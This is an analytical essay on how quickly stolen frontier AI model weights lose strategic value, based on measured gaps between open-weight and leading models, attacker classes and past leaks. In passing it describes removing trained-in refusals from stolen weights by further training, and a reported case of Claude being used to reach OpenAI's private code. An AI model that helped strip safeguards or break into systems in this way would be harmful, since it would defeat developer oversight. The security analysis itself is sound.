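# How quickly stolen frontier AI model weights lose their strategic value

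## What a thief gets, and why its value falls

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to questions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without asking its developer. The companies that build the most capable models of the day, called frontier models, mostly keep their weights secret and expect foreign spies to try to steal them. Analysts disagree about how much a successful theft would be worth, partly because they disagree about how quickly that value would fall. The thief's advantage starts to shrink on the day of the theft, because the thief's own engineers might eventually have built something as good, other developers publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download (open-weight models), and the victim will probably have a better model before long.

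### What is in the file

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the text so far into lists of numbers, combines these with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The model adds one token to the text and repeats the calculation. Before training, the weights are random and the output is meaningless. The developer then runs the model over a very large body of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights by tiny amounts to improve the prediction. After training, the weights hold most of what the model can do, in a form that nobody can simply read. They stay fixed until the developer trains the model further.

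Training is the expensive part of making a model, and a thief who copies the file avoids that expense and pays only to run the model. The security levels now in common use come from a report on securing model weights by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the kind of chip used for training) and, by rumour, more than ten terabytes of data. Inference, which means running a finished model, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would have bought about 16 trillion tokens of output, or about 12 trillion words.

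Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, estimated the saving at hundreds of millions of dollars at least in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo thought the true figure was higher, because training costs leave out talent and infrastructure, and called the cost of computing power for inference negligible by comparison. That was fair for short chatbot answers in 2024 but is less so now. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers get better results by letting a model use much more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. A state that wants a stolen model to do the work of thousands of engineers therefore needs a great many chips.

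The developer also can't supervise a stolen copy. A developer who sells access to a model over the internet can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but can do neither once the model runs on someone else's machines. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals the developer trained into the model by training it a little further, a danger that *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also raises.

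### What the copy lacks

A thief who copies the weights gets the product of a training run but learns rather little about how to carry out the next one. The methods and know-how behind a model, its algorithmic insights, are in code, documents and engineers' heads. RAND thought that a thief might infer the architecture, the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit, from the structure of the file, though Nevo cautioned that this doesn't always fully work. The choice of training data, the order of the training stages and the record of what the developer tried and abandoned leave much fainter traces in the weights. Lacking this knowledge is probably a bigger handicap than it used to be, because Bengio and colleagues find that gains in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A copy contains the results of those techniques but no instructions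 for repeating them.

Insights may well be easier to steal than weights, though. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many employees need to know it. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file. This is one reason RAND concentrated on weights, because a company has a reasonable chance of guarding them. A determined spy might take both, or only the code. In September 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's model Claude to reach OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). A thief with the weights and the code that produced them is in a much stronger position than one with the weights alone, and estimates of what a theft is worth can go wrong if they treat the two cases as the same.

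Lacking the training data matters less for a thief with resources, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Missing later updates is a more serious loss, because the victim keeps correcting the model's faults and training its successor, and the thief gets none of that without stealing again or doing further training itself.

Theft of weights also differs from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The distiller sends the other company's model a huge number of questions, which requires no break-in, and trains its own model on the answers. The result is an imitation that may fall short of the original. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, said that six China-based AI firms had run large campaigns of this kind against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity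 Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic made a similar accusation that month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts by Chinese firms to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

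A country gains less from stealing an American model if its firms can already distil American models, which means training their own models on the answers. But a thief who has the weights can distil as much as it likes, because no company can close its account. It can also see the full set of probabilities behind each token, while a paying customer usually sees only the text. The hardest question to settle is whether this distillation would bring forward the thief's own next model, or whether the stolen model is useful only until another model matches it.

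### The likely thief

RAND sorts the attackers who might steal a model into five classes by resources, and Nevo described the classes to Rodriguez and Harris. The lowest is an amateur with a few days to spare and up to $1,000. The fourth consists mostly of states, which put hundreds of people and up to $10 million into a single operation. Nevo said the most capable countries can run a hundred of these every year. The fifth covers those countries' few top-priority operations, with perhaps thousands of people and a billion dollars.

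The debate about strategic value is nearly always about a thief from the top two classes that also has its own AI industry, which usually means China. A criminal gang could sell a stolen model or extort money with it, but only a country with chips, engineers and a competing research programme can turn one into an advantage over another country. China also has unusual means of stealing a model. It requires researchers and organisations with any footprint there to report the software flaws they find to the government, which Nevo said passes them on to its offensive hackers.

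The companies know that states are after them. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA, and Constantin (2026) describes several such hires in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Their defences against states are still weak. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported assessments that put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is enough to stop criminals. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, told the newspaper this was well below what a company needs against China. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Yet in its own risk report from August, Anthropic treated state attackers with novel techniques as beyond its safeguards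 and added that no frontier developer can handle them, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

### The public record

Nobody has publicly confirmed that anyone, including a state, has stolen the weights of a frontier model that its developer was trying to protect. Bengio and colleagues knew of no such theft as of December 2025, though companies had suffered other breaches. No such theft appears to have come to light in the year since.

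RAND counted at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, though we can learn little about espionage from either. The first was Meta's original Llama in 2023. Nevo recalled that Meta was giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and meant to publish them anyway. Someone with access then posted them. The second was Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral. An employee of one of Mistral's customers uploaded it anonymously to a public website in 2024.

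The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because a state that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet. Intruders can also go unnoticed for a long time. Investigators attribute the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, to a group sponsored by Russian foreign intelligence. The group had about 14 months of undetected access to organisations including the Pentagon and Microsoft, though copying terabytes is easier to notice than copying emails. Without a confirmed theft, nobody outside a secret programme has observed a stolen frontier model losing its value, so all estimates of how fast that happens are inferred from ordinary competition between developers.

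### Does the next model make the stolen one worthless?

In the 2024 interview, Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights are worth less if a new generation of frontier models will soon surpass them. Nevo answered that it depends on what the attacker wants. The point is relevant to competition between countries over who has the most capable models, though theft "might give an attacker years of advantage" over where it would otherwise have been. It hardly matters for misuse, which worried Nevo more, because someone who can use a model to do something terrible can still do it after the company has trained a better one.

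Stolen weights have two kinds of value, which fall for different reasons. Competitive value depends on how the copy compares with other models. Once the thief's own laboratories reach the level of the stolen model, the copy no longer adds much to what they can do. A downloadable model of equal strength has the same effect, possibly sooner, and also gives everyone else the capability. The victim's next model lowers the copy's rank without making it less capable.

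Misuse value depends on what the model can do, regardless of whether better models exist. It falls when defenders prevent the harm or when the same help becomes freely available to everyone. In the second case the theft adds nothing, though the danger remains. Codebreaking is an example. The NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threaten cryptographic systems, and it says that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, as Faisal reports. A stolen model that could reproduce such a discovery would become less useful as the world changed its encryption, but it would remain useful against the stored messages even after better models appeared.

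Nevo's "years" calls for some caution, because Nevo offered no calculation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly warns that thieves could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The answer must vary a great deal with the attacker. A state with no AI industry might never train its own frontier model, so for it years could be an underestimate. China's laboratories build their own strong models and, if the US agencies are right, already distil American ones. For them years looks high, unless the stolen model also speeds up work on its successors or was itself far ahead of anything public. A stolen model could be that far ahead because developers use models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* treats these unreleased models as high-value targets, but judges them no easier to steal than released ones and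 possibly harder.

How much a head start matters depends on where AI is going. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. People who hold the short-timeline view expect AI able to automate most AI research within a few years, and think a few months gained around that time could settle who leads afterwards. Gradualists expect AI's effects on power and wealth to build over decades, without one decisive moment. They see a stolen model as a useful piece of technology that ages quickly, and its owner still has to do the slow work of putting it to use.

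## How to count the months a theft gains

A theft gains the thief the time it would otherwise have needed to match the stolen model. If a state copies a model in January that its own laboratories would have matched by July, the theft gains it six months, regardless of how long the victim worked on the model or how much it spent. *AI Security Priorities* warns of years of lost advantage, but that would be right only for a thief that was years away from matching the stolen model.

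### Months gained and the window of use

A thief can't use every month it gains, because it first has to get the stolen model working. The time that remains is the window of use:

W = L − d

L, the months gained, is the number of months from the day of the theft that the thief would have needed to reach the stolen model's level some other way. The delay between copying the file and getting useful work from it is d, and the window is W.

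If L is six months and d is one month, a thief that copies the model on 1 January has it working on 1 February and would have had its own equivalent on 1 July, so the window is five months. The gain is largest on the day of the theft and shrinks by a month every month. By 1 May the thief is two months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. On 1 July the gain is zero, because the thief would by then have had an equally good model anyway, even though the copy still runs as well as before.

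Six months is a fair guess for how far China trails the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast of the next few years, puts its leading Chinese company about six months behind when the Chinese government plans a theft.

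The calculation holds only if the stolen model doesn't speed up the thief's own development. If the copy helps the thief's engineers build their next model faster, that model replaces the copy before July. W then gets shorter even though the thief is better off, so W is a poor measure of the value of a model that speeds up research.

### Models stolen before release

In the example, the thief took the model on the day the victim released it. Published comparisons usually measure from release too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, compared publicly released models when it put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. But a thief inside a company's network can copy a model before its release. If the thief in the example copies the model three months before release, its own laboratories still won't match the model until 1 July, so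 L rises to nine months and the window to eight. If it copies the model three months after release, L falls to three months and the window to two.

The formula leaves out another benefit of an early theft. Once a company has released a model, a state can often rent it, through a front company if necessary, so a stolen copy adds little for everyday work. Before release, the state can't rent or distil the model. The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argued for similar reasons that unreleased models were the real risk to American interests. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee is more guarded, and sees decent value in an unreleased model if it speeds up AI research but perhaps not otherwise. That condition seems too strict to me as a rule for all thieves, because a military hacking unit could also use three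 extra months.

The longer a company keeps a finished model private, the earlier a thief could steal it before release. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders recall that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the first stage of training on text, about seven months before releasing it, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten. A seven-month head start would raise L from six months to thirteen. That overstates the gain somewhat, because the thief would still have to do the later training that makes a pretrained model useful. Buck and Anders think competition now pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them, but that the delay could grow again if one company pulled well ahead. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* explains that a company has a strong reason to guard a private model that speeds up its research.

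A thief could also put some internal models to use sooner. Companies keep versions without safeguards for testing and research, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) describes, and a thief who took one wouldn't need to train out the refusals.

### One theft or standing access

In *AI 2027*, China's leaders believe they can steal the weights "perhaps only once", because the victim will notice and tighten its security. They must either take the current model or wait for a better one that they may no longer be able to reach. With a single chance, the best time to steal is just after the victim finishes a model far beyond anything the thief could soon build, and well before its release. The fictional spies roughly follow this timing, waiting until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model the company has decided not to release.

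Suppose instead that the thief keeps its access to the company's systems, and that the victim finishes a new model every three months, which the thief copies at once. The thief's own laboratories would still need six months to match each model, and it still needs one month to get each copy working. It therefore gets each new capability five months sooner for as long as the access lasts. The gain doesn't fall to zero during that time, because each new copy is working before the thief's laboratories would have matched the previous model. Once the victim shuts the thief out, the last copy loses its value as it would after a single theft.

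*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses this possibility to argue that no country can count on a large lead. If companies can't prevent theft by states, rivals "may always catch up" by stealing again, provided they are skilled enough to use and improve what they take. They would need a lot of luck to succeed every time. Banerjee suspects that attackers might get only "one chance", since a company would tighten its security after a theft, but wouldn't be surprised if they got many. The SolarWinds intruders had 14 months, which would have been enough to steal four or five models at a rate of one every three months, though a thief of weights would be easier to notice.

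### The thief, the victim and everyone else

A thief can be ahead on one comparison and behind on another. In the example of the model copied on 1 January, if the victim releases a better one on 1 April, the thief falls behind the victim again but is still three months ahead of where it would have been without the theft. If another developer then publishes the weights of a model as good as the stolen one on 1 May, the thief loses its advantage over third countries, which can download the new model. The thief also stops gaining anything itself, because it could have downloaded that model too. L is then four months instead of six, and the window is three months.

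So L ends when the thief builds a model that matches the stolen one or can download one for free, whichever comes first. Epoch AI points out that nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so for China the two dates will probably be close together. A Chinese laboratory that matched the stolen model would probably release the weights, and everyone else would have the capability soon afterwards. If it kept the model private, China would stop gaining from the theft but would still be ahead of countries that rely on downloads.

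Discussions of an AI race mostly compare the thief with the victim, and a single theft closes that gap only briefly. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep gaining the ability to do more valuable tasks. A thief with one stolen copy has the same problem. Six months after the theft in *AI 2027*, the Chinese company is two months behind again and progressing at half the victim's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

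A two-month lag can represent more progress than a six-month lag, because the pace of research changes. By that point in the story, AI has made the American company's research on algorithms 25 times faster, so two months of it equal about four years at the old human pace. Buck and Anders similarly point out that each month of inside information would cover far more progress if AI research sped up sharply.

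### Gaps that have closed and gaps that are still open

Nobody knows L on the day of a theft, because it depends on when someone will match the stolen model. Researchers can only measure backward-looking gaps, which have already closed. They take a model that has just caught up, find when a leading model first reached the same level, and count the months between the two. The value of a theft depends on the forward-looking gap, which starts from today's best model and runs until others match it.

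yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a convenient example. The open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on a widely used index of test scores 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 came out. That is a sound measurement of a gap that had closed. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and the stronger GPT-5.5 on 23 April, well before GLM-5.2 arrived. A spy who stole GPT-5.5 in June would have wanted to know when an open model would match *that*, and the 3.4 months don't give the answer.

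To measure the backward gap, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day, finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counts the days since. It then averages the results. For the first five months of 2026, the average was four months. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of repeated estimates of their scores. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the average rose to six months. For the same models and a one-month delay, a thief's window would be three months under the looser rule and five under the stricter one.

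Researchers can also measure the gap in scores on any given day, without waiting for anyone to catch up. Epoch put it at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover. At OpenAI's pace, open developers would need about as long to reach the current frontier, twice the looser backward figure. This calculation is rough, and distillation could well make them faster, but it gives some idea of how much the forward and backward gaps can differ.

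Extending a trend in past gaps is riskier still. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend in the gap between open and closed models and, with some caveats, projected that it would reach zero on that date. The date has passed, and the best closed models are still ahead.

### A thief that is already level

If a thief's own models are as good as the victim's, L is zero and the theft gains nothing. Judging when two developers are level is harder. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a public ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). By that measure, China had no reason to steal Sol.

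British and American government evaluators then tested K3 on offensive hacking and found it far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautions that its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than those for other models, because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Still, the two results suggest that each thing a thief wants to do needs its own L. Stealing Sol might have gained a thief nothing in writing and conversation but months in breaking into computers. A thief that is level with every released model may also be well behind the unreleased ones.

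### A thief with no AI industry

A state with no AI industry can download open models like anyone else, so its L runs until one of them matches the stolen model. Since the strongest open models are mostly Chinese, such a state gains about as many months as China does. Its gain would last for years, or be permanent, only if nobody published weights.

The thief will probably be able to use fewer of those months. If a country needs five months to assemble enough chips and engineers, and an equally good open model is four months away, the free model will arrive a month before the stolen one is working. For a similar reason, Banerjee doubts that other governments would pay much for stolen weights, although some might pay $100 million or more.

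In *AI 2027*, Russia regularly steals algorithmic secrets from American companies but gains little from them because it has no major AI project. Weights are more useful to such a country, since it can run a model without knowing how to build the next one. Stolen weights would be worth much more if nobody ever released an equivalent model for free, for instance because Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

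## The measured gap between frontier and downloadable models

When DeepSeek published V4 Pro in April 2026, its own test results placed the model about two months behind the leading American ones. yaroslavvb calculated a gap of 2.2 months using scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. This was the smallest of the 23 gaps in that comparison. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months. A thief that needs a month to get a stolen model running would therefore have about one month to use it before downloadable models caught up if the gap is two months, or seven if CAISI is right.

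The three figures come from different tests and different ways of counting, and so do most of the other published estimates.

### How Epoch AI gets four months

Epoch AI's average gap of four months for early 2026 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model. A single benchmark can't compare models across this period, because tests that were hard in 2023 are now too easy to separate the leaders, and nearly every model from 2023 fails today's hard tests. Epoch uses a statistical model to find the scores that best explain each AI model's results on the benchmarks it took. The units are arbitrary; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

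Kimi K2.6 shows how a score can be converted into a lag in months. Moonshot published it on 20 April 2026, and Epoch scored it at 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025. K2.6 would therefore have been the highest-scoring model as late as 17 November, 154 days before its actual release, which puts it five months behind on the day it came out. Counting from the release of GPT-5, the model it beat, would give more than eight months.

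The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's interval for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159 and its interval for Gemini 3 Pro from 151 to 161, so K2.6 might be the better model. Epoch's 5% rule treats a model as having caught up with another if it scores higher in at least 5% of the repeated estimates. If K2.6 meets that threshold against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro but not against GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, its gap falls from five months to two and a half. The rule favors the follower. Epoch's stricter average of six months is probably the better number for valuing a theft, because a model with only a small chance of being as good as the stolen one is a poor substitute for it.

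Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months, or about 7 points, in October 2025 and at four months, or 8 points, in May 2026. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the gap widened, because the October figure is an average over almost three years and the May figure covers five months. Epoch also re-estimates the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can change between tables. OpenAI's o3 went from 144 in the October table to 147 in the later ones, while GPT-5 stayed at 150.

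Other evidence conflicts on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. yaroslavvb estimates that it peaked near ten months in December 2024 and then shrank. When results from 17 benchmarks are compared one at a time, the gap is smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. Confident claims that open models are catching up or falling behind are probably based on one set of tests.

### Points and months

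The time it takes to gain 8 points depends on how fast models are improving. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Before then, it rose by 6 points a year. An 8-point gain takes about seven months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one.

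Progress also comes in jumps, so a small difference in score can make a large difference in months. DeepSeek released V4 Pro four days after K2.6. In Epoch's September 2026 data, V4 Pro scores 149.2, just below GPT-5, and K2.6 scores 151.0, just above it. A strict count therefore puts V4 Pro more than eight months behind the frontier and K2.6 only five. V4 Pro's score is also consistent with CAISI's judgment that the model is about as capable as GPT-5.

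The gap narrowed in the summer of 2026, partly because the highest score rose by less than one point between late April and mid-August. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within about 5 points of the leader, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports the same gap for 1 September.

Both measures matter to a thief, because the gap in points shows how much better the stolen model is than what the thief could otherwise use, and the gap in months shows how long it will stay better. When progress is slow, a modest lead in points could last more than a year.

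### Tests that developers had not seen

CAISI's method resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives every model a capability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, then scales them so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

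V4 Pro did well on familiar public tests. It scored 90% on graduate-level science questions and 96% on a mathematics competition, compared with 96% and 99% for GPT-5.5. It did much worse on tests that CAISI or others had kept private. On one that involves rewriting working programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%.

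Some suspicion of CAISI's results is fair, because it is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and its job includes assessing the state of that competition. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also ran V4 Pro on chips it rented itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the gap.

Results on the 17 benchmarks are consistent with this. On each benchmark, the gap is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score, say 50%, and an open model reaching it. Measuring this at every 5% step, and excluding cases where nobody had tested an obvious contender, gives about 110 gaps. The current gap is 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

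The most likely reason is that followers train harder towards public tests, or let some of the questions slip into their training data. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own index. But private tests can also overstate the gap. People who run them on Chinese models often pay an outside company to host the models, and a badly configured host lowers the score. Some private tests have partly leaked to the leading American companies, which would make those companies look further ahead than they are. These faults may account for a month or two of the difference, but probably not all of it.

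### The gap at release and afterwards

The newest estimate of the gap, from Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, is also among the shortest. It uses an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models across years. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

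Each open model falls further behind the frontier until the next one comes out, which explains some of the disagreement between sources. Raschka and yaroslavvb measure the gap when each open model is released, while Epoch AI averages it over every day, including the weeks just before the next release. If a new best open model came out every 100 days, and each was 64 days behind at release, the average gap would be 64 + 50 = 114 days, close to Epoch's four months.

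The measured gap also depends on the index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The firm's other index has Kimi level with Fable 5.1.

Mozilla used data from METR, which estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model can complete half the time. Mozilla's fit puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Since the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. The agreement with Epoch AI is mildly reassuring because the two measure different things.

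If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, a country that depends on downloads would gain about six months from a theft instead of three. This is a rough estimate based on Raschka's figures, in which the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December.

### How long leading models went unmatched

All these gaps are backward-looking. A thief cares about the forward-looking gap, which is how long a stolen model would stay ahead of every downloadable one. Epoch AI's scores up to September 2026 also give this gap for models that have since lost their lead. The table lists several models that set a record on the index, each with the first downloadable model that scored higher.

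| Leading model | Released | First downloadable model to score higher | Months unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 8 |
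| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by 1 September 2026 | Almost 6 so far |

Ten models, including four not in the table, set a record between September 2024 and February 2026. They went unmatched by downloadable models for four to nine months, with a median of about seven. The median is longer than Epoch's four-month average mainly because this comparison is strict and starts on each model's first day.

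These are still estimates from noisy scores. Record scores are often partly luck, which makes the followers look slower than they are. But the median excludes the most recent leaders because no follower had matched them yet, which makes it a little too short.

Estimates of when a downloadable model matched GPT-4o differ, which shows how much the measured gap can depend on the tests. By Epoch's scores, Llama 3.1 405B matched it after 71 days, and Raschka gives the same figure. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, which uses four benchmarks suited to each period, finds no match until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

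### From downloadable models to a rival state

China's own companies have their models before anyone can download them. Willison noted that Moonshot was selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights. Counting from that date cuts Raschka's 64 days to 52, and Moonshot must have had the model working internally for some time before. The difference is larger for Alibaba, which has tended to sell access to its largest models and keep the weights. Its Qwen3.7-Max passed Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch's index in May 2026, two months before Kimi K3 did. If spies had stolen Gemini 3 Pro on its release day, China would have gained about six months, while a country relying on downloads would have gained eight. So figures for open models overstate L for China, by weeks in some cases and by a couple of months in others.

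Published figures understate the lead of frontier models over downloadable ones if OpenAI or Anthropic has a stronger model in-house. Epoch AI can't score a model that hardly anyone outside the company has tested, and it points out that leading companies don't always release their best models.

If Chinese companies already practice distillation, training on the answers of American models, the measured gap is shorter than it would be through their own work alone. It is still a fair guide to L as long as they can keep doing this. It would underestimate L if American companies managed to block them, and it underestimates L for an unreleased model, which nobody outside the company can query. Analysts should also avoid subtracting more months for distillation from a gap it has already narrowed, since that would count it twice.

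Benchmarks may also miss some of what makes a model useful at work. The leading companies have more paying customers and so more evidence of where their models fail. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead in one area by training directly on their users' feedback. If so, a stolen model would stay more useful than downloadable models for a while after they had matched its benchmark scores.

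About six months seems a reasonable central guess for how long a general-purpose model would keep its strategic value if China stole it on the day of its release. The private tests are a reason to guess higher, and China's unpublished models are a reason to guess lower. Anything from three to nine months is defensible. Measurements of the gap on specific skills mostly fall in the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that gap for hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

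### The two leaks

The leaks of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu are the closest thing to a real test of how fast leaked weights lose their value. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and someone posted the weights online in early March. Epoch AI gives the largest version a score of 109.7. No downloadable model scored higher until Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, about four and a half months after the leak. The largest version of Llama 2 scores 113.6. The gap may have been shorter, because scores from that period are very uncertain. Falcon-40B, which a research institute in the United Arab Emirates released in May, scores six points lower than LLaMA but is within LLaMA's margin of error.

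LLaMA was at the frontier only briefly, if at all. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, within two weeks of the leak, and Epoch scores it 16 points higher than LLaMA. A spy who stole GPT-4 that day would have had a model with no downloadable equal for 16 months. Although the two models came out within weeks of each other, GPT-4 kept its value more than three times as long because it started much further ahead.

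Miqu appeared online in January 2024. Epoch has no score for it, so any estimate of when another downloadable model matched it is a guess. In April, Mistral published Mixtral 8x22B and Meta published Llama 3 70B, and both scored higher than any earlier downloadable model on the index. If either was the first to match Miqu, the leaked model stayed ahead for less than three months.

Neither developer guarded its file as closely as companies now guard frontier models. Both files also became available to everyone at once, so no country gained a lead over another. In LLaMA's case, Meta itself released the better model that followed the leaked one, and it already knew how to build it.

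## Falling replacement cost and falling rank

In the months after LLaMA leaked, better models came out, and training a model as good as LLaMA became cheaper. Analysts call both changes depreciation, but they matter to different people. A model's replacement cost is what it would cost today to train an equally capable one, and its rank is its position among existing models. Replacement cost falls fairly steadily as chips and methods improve, while rank can drop overnight when a rival releases something better.

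### Why a model gets cheaper to match

Replacement cost falls because chips do more calculation per dollar and because developers learn to reach the same capability with less calculation. Researchers call the second cause algorithmic progress, although it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. The two rates multiply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in hardware at about 1.3 times a year and in algorithms at about 3 times, so matching a given model gets 3.9 times cheaper each year. If that is rounded to four, the cost after t years is

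C(t) = C₀ / 4^t

where C₀ is the cost at the start. A model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $500 million to match after six months, $250 million after a year and about $62 million after two. Its replacement cost has a half-life of six months.

Some older cases fit this rate. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold fall each year. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing power to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of a little over threefold a year.

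The formula covers only the computing power for the final training run. A follower also needs engineers who know the better methods, and Pilz and colleagues note that the leading developers now publish very little about theirs. It also needs chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so buyers may not get the full benefit of better hardware.

### How fast the cost falls

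The threefold figure for algorithms comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). The study covered only pretraining, so it missed the later techniques that have driven much of the recent progress.

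*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with two similar ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year, and another estimate is threefold. The threefold estimate is for the cost of running models, while Epoch AI's is for the cost of training them, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

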